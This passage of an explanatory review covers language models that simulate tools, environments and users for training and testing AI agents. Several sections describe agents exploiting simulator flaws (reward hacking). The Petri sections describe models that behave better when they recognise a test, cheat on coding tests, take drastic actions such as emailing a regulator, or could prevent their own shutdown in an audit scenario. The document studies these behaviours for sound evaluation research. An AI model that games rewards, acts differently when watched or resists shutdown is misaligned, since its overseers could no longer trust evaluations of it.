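|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Average of all seven agents | 30.2% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 33.7% |

Checking helped every agent, but most by only a few points, and on average two checks helped as much as fifty. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations the simulator predicts less well.

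This is a much easier task for the simulator than simulating an environment for training. The simulator is given the true history of the session and has to predict only whether one purchase will succeed, so its mistakes don't carry over into later predictions. The study didn't include an agent that is simply told to think again before buying, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the purchase rather than from the simulator's prediction.

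### When practice makes an agent worse

Training in a simulation can make an agent worse. For *Agent World Model*, Wang and colleagues trained three agents in GPT-5's simulations and tested them on three benchmarks. Of the nine scores, four were higher than the untrained agents' scores, four were lower and one was the same. The largest agent's score fell from 36.7% to 31.4% on τ²-bench, and from 65.4% to 48.9% on the benchmark's shop tasks.

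The practice tasks contained no conversation with a customer, which τ²-bench requires. That can't fully explain the result, because an agent of the same size that practised the same tasks in environments written as code rose to 39.0%. The researchers didn't investigate what the agent had learned from GPT-5 that hurt it.

One possibility in any such case is that the agent learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

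J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

J is a policy's value in the real environment, and Ĵ is its value in the simulator. The policy with the lower value in the real environment has the higher value in the simulator.

Suppose five callers each want a room at the hotel, which has two rooms. The agent earns 1 point for each promise the hotel can keep and loses 1 for each it can't. Checking availability takes time and loses the agent 0.1 points. Because of a bug, the simulated hotel is never full.

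| Policy | Simulated hotel | Real hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Check before promising a room | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Promise without checking | 5 | −1 |

Reinforcement learning in this simulator would train the agent to skip the check, because skipping it earns more reward. This would happen even if the agent never discovered the bug or intended to cheat.

The paper proves that such pairs almost always exist when the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies. The exceptions are simulators that rank every policy exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy has the same value. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. But the proof doesn't establish whether training would find the preferred policy, or how much worse that policy is, and the difference could be as small as a thousandth of a point. The paper also proves that, under a looser definition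 of exploitation, safety is guaranteed over a limited horizon, calculated from Lobel and Parr's bound.

The Qwen Team argued that testing its agents in real environments rules out the possibility that they had exploited the simulator. The tests do show that exploitation doesn't explain the improvement, but it could still have happened. An agent could gain 10 points from useful practice and lose 4 to bad habits learned by exploiting the simulator, and the test would show only the net gain of 6.

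### Mixing in real results

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, designed a way to limit the damage during training. Their agents write machine-learning programs, and running each program to see how well it works is slow. A language model predicts the score instead. The predicted score, r̂, differs from the true score, r, in two ways:

r̂ = r + b + ξ

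The noise, ξ, averages out to zero over many predictions, but the bias, b, doesn't. For example, the model might always overrate programs with impressive comments. The researchers prove that, under standard assumptions, the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one by an amount that includes a term that more training doesn't shrink. This term is proportional to B², where B is the largest possible bias.

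Their remedy is to run the programs for real in about 10% of the groups of attempts. They use these results to learn a correction from predicted scores to true ones, which they update throughout training. When the corrected predictions still disagree with the real results, they give the real results more weight. Training was three to four times faster than when every program was run, and the agents did at least as well.

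The correction can stretch or compress the scale of predicted scores, but it never reverses their order, which limits how well it can prevent exploitation. If the model rates a bad program above a good one, the corrected scores can at best tie. The agent can learn that the good program is better only from the attempts that the researchers run for real. For the hotel, this means letting the agent make some practice bookings on a test copy of the real system, including some on nights when the hotel is full.

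## Can simulated environments be used to test AI agents?

When researchers use a simulator to test agents rather than train them, its mistakes directly affect the published scores. Suppose a simulated hotel keeps listing room 101 as free after a guest has booked it. An agent that checks the list and books the room again will fail for overbooking because the simulator's list was wrong. If the simulator instead confirms a second booking for a room it lists as occupied, an agent that never checks will pass. Someone reading the transcript of the failure would probably spot the first mistake. The second is harder to catch because people have less reason to read transcripts of successes.

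### ToolEmu: finding dangerous actions without the danger

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 imitated an agent's tools so that the agent could make expensive or harmful mistakes without causing real damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the pioneer of this method. ToolEmu had 144 test cases and 311 tools, and a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox (an isolated environment with working software).

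*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a later study that used ToolEmu, explains that the user's instructions in ToolEmu are harmless but leave something out. The agent fails if it fills the gap with a risky guess. In a hotel version, the manager might ask the agent to cancel "the Okafor booking" when two guests have that name. ToolEmu also has an adversarial setting, in which the simulator sets up situations that make mistakes more likely, so here it would make sure there were two Okafors. This finds failures quickly, but the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

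Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified as real-world risks. The survey calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but that term normally means something else:

share confirmed = flagged runs with a real failure / all flagged runs

false positive rate = safe runs flagged by mistake / all safe runs

The 68.8% is the first of these, and calculating the second from it would also require knowing how many runs were safe. Neither figure measures how many real failures the simulation missed.

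Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. If reviewers would have judged the usual share of those failures to be realistic, about 16% of its runs contained a mistake that could happen outside the simulation. That rate is high enough to be worrying, but the estimate is too rough to distinguish two agents whose failure rates differ by a few percentage points.

The survey argues that less realistic tests make agents look safer. It compares an unsafe rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu with rates of 50–86% in OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in isolated containers. This is weak evidence because the 23.9% is for the safest agent and the two benchmarks have different tasks. The survey's own experiment ranked twelve models on four safety benchmarks, and the rankings barely agreed (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). To measure a simulator's effect on scores, researchers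 have to keep the tasks the same and change only the simulator.

### StableToolBench: replacing tools that stop working

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used simulation to solve a reliability problem in ToolBench, an existing benchmark that tested agents on a large collection of live online services. When Guo and colleagues tried these services, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Agents also scored lower than they had in the original ToolBench paper.

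The replacement first looks for a stored response to the same request. If there isn't one, it calls the real service. If that call fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the service's documentation and up to five real examples. The system stores every new response, so repeating a request gives the same answer.

Reusing a saved answer when a request is repeated suits a currency converter but not a booking system. If an agent finds two free rooms, books one and checks availability again, it would still be told that two rooms are free.

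Guo and colleagues tested the simulator by disabling up to half of the working services. The agents' scores fell a lot when the missing services returned errors, but barely changed when GPT-4 Turbo simulated their responses. However, they only wanted the simulated responses to be reasonable. A simulated weather service can return a made-up temperature, and the agent can pass by reporting it.

Human reviewers compared real and simulated responses from 70 services and couldn't reliably tell which were real. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a reviewer judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

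Finally, they changed the simulator, testing two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at two levels of randomness each. The eight agents ranked in the same order in three of the four settings. In the fourth, two agents less than a point apart swapped places. That is reassuring, but two versions of one model probably make many of the same mistakes. In the researchers' reruns with the finished store, 76–97% of calls received stored responses, so the simulator has only a limited effect on the score in normal use. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) later trained specialised models to simulate more than 7,000 services.

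### OccuBench: jobs with no public test environment

OccuBench, which Hu and colleagues released in April 2026, has 382 tasks based on jobs such as emergency triage, customs processing and train dispatch. Few of these jobs have a public environment for testing agents, so Gemini 3 Flash simulates one. It works from the rules, tools, starting state and field notes in its prompt, with no separate record of the state. An automatic verifier checks the agent's run against a list of requirements.

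GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of the tasks, the most of the 15 models tested, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%). No model was best in every industry, but some of the industry scores are based on very few tasks. The science scores, for example, are all consistent with a total of 16 tasks, which would make each task worth about 6 points.

Hu and colleagues also instructed the simulator to introduce faults. By default, each run has two faults, and each fault affects two calls in a row. The agent can get the correct response by trying again later. Nine models averaged 67.5% without faults and 62.6% when the faults were visible errors such as timeouts. When the simulator left out data or returned old values without warning, the average fell to 53.4%. With a mixture of both, it was 54.4%.

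The agents seem to struggle mainly with noticing that something is missing. But language models also leave things out without being told to, as they did in EnvSimBench, so a model simulating a hotel might accidentally omit an available room even in the supposedly fault-free condition.

### What happened when the simulator changed

Hu and colleagues ran eight of the agents on the same tasks with two other models as the simulator. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

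| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
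| Average | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

They measured how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of agents:

agreement = pairs in the same order / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight agents form 28 pairs, and the Gemini and Qwen simulators ranked 24 of them (85.7%) in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator ranks agents reliably, and that the four exceptions involve small gaps between mid-ranked agents, but two of those gaps aren't small. Kimi beat MiniMax by 10.2 points in Gemini's simulation and lost by 2.3 in Qwen's. The Qwen agent beat GLM-5 by 7.3 points in Gemini's simulation and also lost by 2.3 in Qwen's.

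The GPT-5.2 simulator cut the average score by more than half, but it ranked 21 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order as the Gemini simulator, with one tie. Agreement between rankings is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right. These results might help a company choose between GPT-5.2 and MiniMax, but the company can't use them to determine whether GPT-5.2 would complete 80% or 42% of its tasks.

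Hu and colleagues blame the low scores on GPT-5.2's poor simulation. They give three examples in which, they say, Claude Opus 4.6 did everything right and the simulator made it fail. The published transcripts are less clear:

- The agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, which is a real error. But the agent put the patient in one of those, although its instructions specified the vacated room.
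- The agent needed a database specialist, and GPT-5.2 left the right person off the list. That person is tier 2, and the agent had asked for tier 3 and above. In Gemini's simulation, it had asked for tier 2 and above.
- GPT-5.2 refused a product return because the 30-day limit had passed. The scenario doesn't call for this check, but the order record gives both the limit and a delivery date in 2023, so a real shop might have refused too.

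The comparison also favours Gemini, because Hu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to create the tasks and discarded any that no agent could solve in its simulation. A task that depends on one of Gemini's habits would still be kept. Qwen's scores suggest that most tasks don't depend on such habits, so GPT-5.2 is probably the worse simulator here. But nobody knows how accurate the 67.9% is without a real hospital or shop to compare it with. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator is "part of the evaluation apparatus, not a neutral observer".

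### Petri: auditing a model's behaviour

Other simulated tests check for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher gives a short description of a scenario to an *auditor* model, which invents the details and plays the user. When the tested model calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A separate model then judges the transcript.

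The latest major version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can modify each independently. Anthropic has handed development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that the tool doesn't depend on any AI developer. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 kinds of behaviour to score.

The scenario in a Petri audit needs to be realistic enough for the tested model to behave as it would in real use, but there is usually no particular real system it has to match.

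### Why recognising a test matters

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p when it takes a situation to be real and at rate p′ when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the evaluator measures

measured rate = q p′ + (1 − q) p

Suppose a hotel agent makes 10% of its room promises without checking availability in real use, but only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, less than a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

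This can happen without any plan to deceive the evaluators, because training may have made the model more cautious in situations that resemble tests. A model could also be *less* careful when it thinks the guests are fictional, in which case the test would exaggerate the problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero.

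Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some come from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority, and removing these could remove what the test is meant to measure. Others come from the simulated environment, such as tool responses that contradict each other. Errors in tracking the environment's state can therefore both mislead the tested model and reveal that it is in a test.

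For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks some of them missed opportunities to misbehave because the new scenarios made those opportunities less obvious.

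### How realistic the audits look

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) therefore show a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and ask which is real. The *realism win rate* is how often the judge picks the audit, so it should be about 50% if the judge can't tell them apart.

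Ahlqvist and colleagues used the tested model as the judge. They also tried to improve the audits with a method they call critique refinement. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the tested model criticises each one, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
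|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These rates are low, but comparing two finished transcripts is easier than noticing something odd in the middle of one conversation, so 1% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 recognises 99% of audits while they are happening. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the ability to tell the transcripts apart as closer to an upper bound on recognition, and how often models say unprompted that they are being tested as a lower bound. The improvement may be partly an artefact, because the same model chose the auditor's actions and judged the result.

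The unusual scenarios explain only part of the problem. The simulated users and tools also made the audits recognizable. Ahlqvist and colleagues started some audits with the opening requests from 50 real coding sessions, so that the real and simulated transcripts had the same task. For the two Claude models, no single method reached a win rate of 20%.

Kissane and colleagues made audits more realistic by giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. This raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% on five coding scenarios, in which the tested model must fix code that can't pass its tests and is told not to change the tests. Greater realism didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Recognising the test may not affect this behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

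The same materials barely helped in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to only 15.0%, or 19.3% when they also added the materials. The judge also often mistook harmful requests from real users for tests. Some scenarios may therefore never reach a win rate of 50%, however good the simulation is.

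Making an audit more realistic can also change what it tests. GPT-5.5 behaved better in audits refined through critique than in the standard ones. Its worst behaviour in the standard audits was mostly drastic action, such as emailing a regulator after discovering wrongdoing and finding nobody else to contact, and the more realistic audits never created that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse, because the more realistic audits hid harmful requests in routine work and the model more often went along with them. Better behaviour in a more realistic audit therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safer than it seemed.

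Auditors can also start from real use, which leaves them less to invent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with the identifying details removed and has a new model write the next response. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does something similar with public coding sessions. But if the new model takes an action that the original didn't, the recording won't contain the result, so the tool has to be run or simulated.

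### Three checks for a simulated test

| Check | Studies that performed it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents rank the same under different simulators? | OccuBench, with three models; StableToolBench, with two versions of one model | Mistakes that the simulators share, and scores that are all too high or too low |
| Do the results match the real system on a sample? | StableToolBench, for services that still worked; OpenAI, for conversations | Errors in situations outside the sample |
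| Do people agree that the reported failures could happen? | ToolEmu | Failures that the simulation hid |

For the first check, researchers should use simulators from different developers and publish the scores as well as the rankings. Anthropic ran Petri 2.0 with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but averaged their results in its main comparison. Separate rankings would show whether the choice of auditor affects the order. Simulated customers need the same check. In *GAUGE* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as the customer lowered the mean reward from 0.32 to 0.21.

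Comparison with the real system is the most informative check and often the hardest to arrange. OpenAI can do it because it sees how its models behave after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI's method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. The realism win rate is a weaker check because it compares how transcripts look and doesn't test whether the model behaves the same way. For OccuBench, a hospital or customs office could run some of the tasks on a test copy of its own system.

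The sample doesn't have to be very large. If the simulator gave the wrong result on one task in 20, the simulated and real results would have less than a 5% chance of agreeing on all of 59 randomly chosen tasks. So if they do agree on all 59, a hotel can be fairly confident that the simulator gives the wrong result on fewer than one task in 20. This conclusion applies only to the agent and the kinds of task in the sample.

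Human reviewers should read some of the runs that passed as well as the failures, because they would otherwise miss cases like an agent selling an occupied room and getting a confirmation.

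## Can a model stand in for a human user?

Most agents serve users, so testing one usually requires a user as well as a set of tools. Benchmark builders tend to have a language model play the user, and in *GAUGE* the scores changed when a different model played that role. Two studies from 2026 used people instead, which shows how far the simulated users were from real ones.

### τ-bench and its simulated customer

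Both studies used *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The databases and tools are ordinary code, and a language model, originally GPT-4, plays only the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Mei wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

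The agent has the shop's rules, and the customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. When the customer ends the conversation, a program calculates

reward = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the database exactly matches the one correct final state. The second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything required, which for Mei means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Either factor is 0 if its condition is not met.

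With scoring this strict, the simulated customer's mistakes can change the agent's score. If the model playing Mei never asks for the second figure, a faultless agent can score 0. If the model recites the whole instruction in its first message, the agent never has to find out what Mei wants. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version, annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer and found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop ones. The errors made the task impossible in 13% of all the airline conversations and 12% of all the shop ones, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 87% on the airline sample.

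In the same benchmark's telecom section, the customer operates a simulated phone, for example by turning airplane mode off. The error rate there was 16%, with 6% critical. The phone's software determines what the customer sees, so the model has less to make up.

Yao and colleagues also measure how often an agent completes the same task in every one of several runs. GPT-4o completed about 61% of shop tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all eight runs. The task and database stay the same, so the variation comes from what the agent and the simulated customer write. A simulated customer that phrases its request much the same way each time would make an agent look more consistent than it is.

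### When people took over the role

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model playing the customer. The same agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and took three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. Each participant did four tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The *calibration error* compares the two kinds of customer:

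calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate with simulated customers at difficulty level i, hᵢ is its success rate with people, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. An error of 0 would mean that, at every level, the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people.

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points, and more than half of it came from two of the six levels. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21.0 points. If every level has an equal share of the conversations, these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0)/6, or 8.6 points.

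Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because they used the same simulated results to sort the tasks by difficulty. For tasks at the 0% level, which failed in every simulated run, results with people could only be the same or better. With only five runs per task, a task with a true success rate of 20% also has a 33% chance of failing every time, so some tasks probably landed at the 0% level by chance. When the researchers reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level.

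The gap at the 60% level is harder to dismiss, although it is based on three tasks. Scoring a second set of simulated runs against the first in the same way would have shown how much of the 15.1 points is noise.

### Which people the simulation matches

The error also depended on who the customer was. It was 11.7 points for White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 20.3 points for Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The dialect difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

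Both comparisons use the same simulated results, which average 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The simulated average is therefore almost right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in this age group. A shop that tested its agent only in simulation would miss this gap.

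For participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points in India, 15.6 in Kenya and 17.6 in Nigeria. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved the match for India by 7.9 points, worsened it for Kenya by 8.6 and barely changed it for Nigeria, so adding a nationality to the prompt is not a dependable fix.

### The User-Sim Index

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks from a pool of 451 people in the United States, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. Their User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100.

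| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Style | Length of messages, politeness, repetition |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan |
| Outcome | The agent's success rates at five levels of difficulty |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent |

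The first four parts are built from simple counts. If a behaviour has the value m for the simulator and h for people, the score is

100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. The style score is the average of this and seven similar measures. The outcome score is 100 × (1 − calibration error), with the error as a fraction. The ratings score uses the same formula, but replaces calibration error with the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's.

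| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcome | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
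| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall index of the 31 simulators. Simulators come closest to people on the outcome score, where GPT-4o nearly matches them despite having one of the lower style scores. A simulated customer can therefore produce roughly the right success rates even if it doesn't write like a real one. For someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds, the outcome score is more relevant than the overall index.

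### Too helpful a customer

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

The transcripts suggest why. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added, without being asked again, that it didn't have the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to a trip the agent had just said was the wrong one.

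Simulated customers also gave generous survey ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a scale with only three levels. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's own scoring, judging the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0. Those rewards could still be correct, because a customer who reads that a refund is on its way may not notice that the agent refunded the wrong item.

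More capable models were not reliably better at the role. OpenAI's newer models mostly scored higher than its older ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 also scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One plausible reason is that developers train assistants to be clear, complete and patient, which customers often are not.

Prompting the model to act like a more difficult user didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was instructed to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get annoyed. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

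### Models trained to write as users

Another approach is to train a model on what users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using about 384,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised each user's overall goal in general terms. The researchers then trained a base model to use that goal and the conversation so far to predict the user's messages and when the user would stop replying. They called the larger version UserLM-8B.

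UserLM-8B did well in tests by Naous and colleagues. A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's and 90% for real users'. It was also much better than GPT-4o at ending a conversation when the real user had. As an assistant solving coding and maths problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they did not test human users on those tasks, so the result shows only that UserLM-8B was harder for GPT-4o to work with.

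It scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many ordinary assistants. It averaged 4.8 names, numbers and similar identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of such models to difficulty following complicated role instructions.

That fits UserLM-8B's training, which used goals that deliberately left out details, while a τ-bench instruction can contain an order number, two requests and a fallback. UserLM-8B also tended to add demands that weren't in its instructions. This makes a coding conversation more varied, but it can cause a τ-bench task to fail, because only one final database counts as correct.

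### What the human baseline measures

The people in both studies were also acting. They were paid to pursue someone else's refund from a written script, which probably affected the results. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the customer responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. They attribute the higher share with people to the ambiguity and misunderstanding that real users bring. That must explain some of it, but a participant told to request two refunds on an order that isn't theirs may also forget one, which a customer who wanted both would be less likely to do.

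Real customers may therefore be easier to serve than these participants. If so, comparison with the 63.6% baseline overstates how easy the "easy mode" is. Testing this would require customers with real orders and a way to score success without a script.

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove careless participants by having GPT-5 grade how well each one played the role. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Its grades therefore affected which human conversations stayed in the data, and could have excluded some of the short, awkward ones that simulators fail to reproduce.

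The behavioural scores are crude as well. A program searches for words and phrases, so "instead" can count as a change of plan whatever the customer meant. The reaction-to-errors score covers every turn, including those where the agent had made no error. And because the formula depends on ratios, a few rare phrases can move the score a lot. A simulator that does something in 2% of turns when people do it in 1% gets 67 points, the same as one that does it in 80% of turns when people do it in 40%.

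Averages also hide how users differ. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole distribution of real and simulated users' behaviour in coding and writing tasks. It reports a large gap between the two across 22 language models and two trained simulators, and finds that a combination of simulators with complementary behaviours matches real users more closely than any of them alone.

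### Newer simulators

Most of the 31 models are old by late 2026. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *MIMESIS*, using a version of the index without the ratings and GPT-5.5 as the agent. They trained their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, on human conversations and on people's reports of why they had sent each message. They also gave it practice at 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements partway through.

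| | Five-part index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 91.8 | 0.081 |
| Osim-8B, trained to simulate people | 80.4 | 0.135 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate people | 80.2 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.1 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3 | 0.208 |

Small models trained to simulate users now score highest, the reverse of the result for UserLM-8B. The scores of general-purpose models have hardly changed. Excluding the ratings, DeepSeek-V3.1's older scores average 76.4, almost the same as GPT-5.5's.

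Phan and colleagues also report that the agent succeeded in 82.4–84.4% of tasks when the three general-purpose models played the customer and 63.6% when people did. But Zhou and colleagues found exactly the same rate with people when GPT-5.2 was the agent. If the newer study reused that figure, part of the 20-point gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. A simulator would then have to be harder to serve than real people to match the baseline, and MIMESIS-9B's low calibration error would be less impressive.

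Another team found a similar gap between simulated customers and people in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026). The default simulated customer scored 67.5 on airline tasks and 72.0 on shop tasks, while people scored 90.7 and 92.5. Personas produced by an automated search scored 73.1 and 74.3. A fixed behaviour called "Fragment" scored 79.6 on shop tasks, higher than the personas from the search.

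The problem also occurs outside customer service. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model playing a user of a conversational search engine wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the model's weights closed the gap after prompting had failed to.

### Pushing back for the wrong reason

A simulator that pushes back as often as people do may still do so at different moments. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had newer models write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

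Luna's replies depended on whether the assistant was right. After endorsements, its rate was 16% when a judge model rated the endorsed belief correct and 58% when it didn't. For real users, the figures were 7% and 12%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

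This matters for tests of whether an assistant gives in to an insistent user. Luna would push mostly when the assistant was wrong and should give in. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges more like people do, but they pushed back far too often, and Sonnet disputed half of all challenges. The older complaint that simulated users are too agreeable doesn't apply to these models in this setting.

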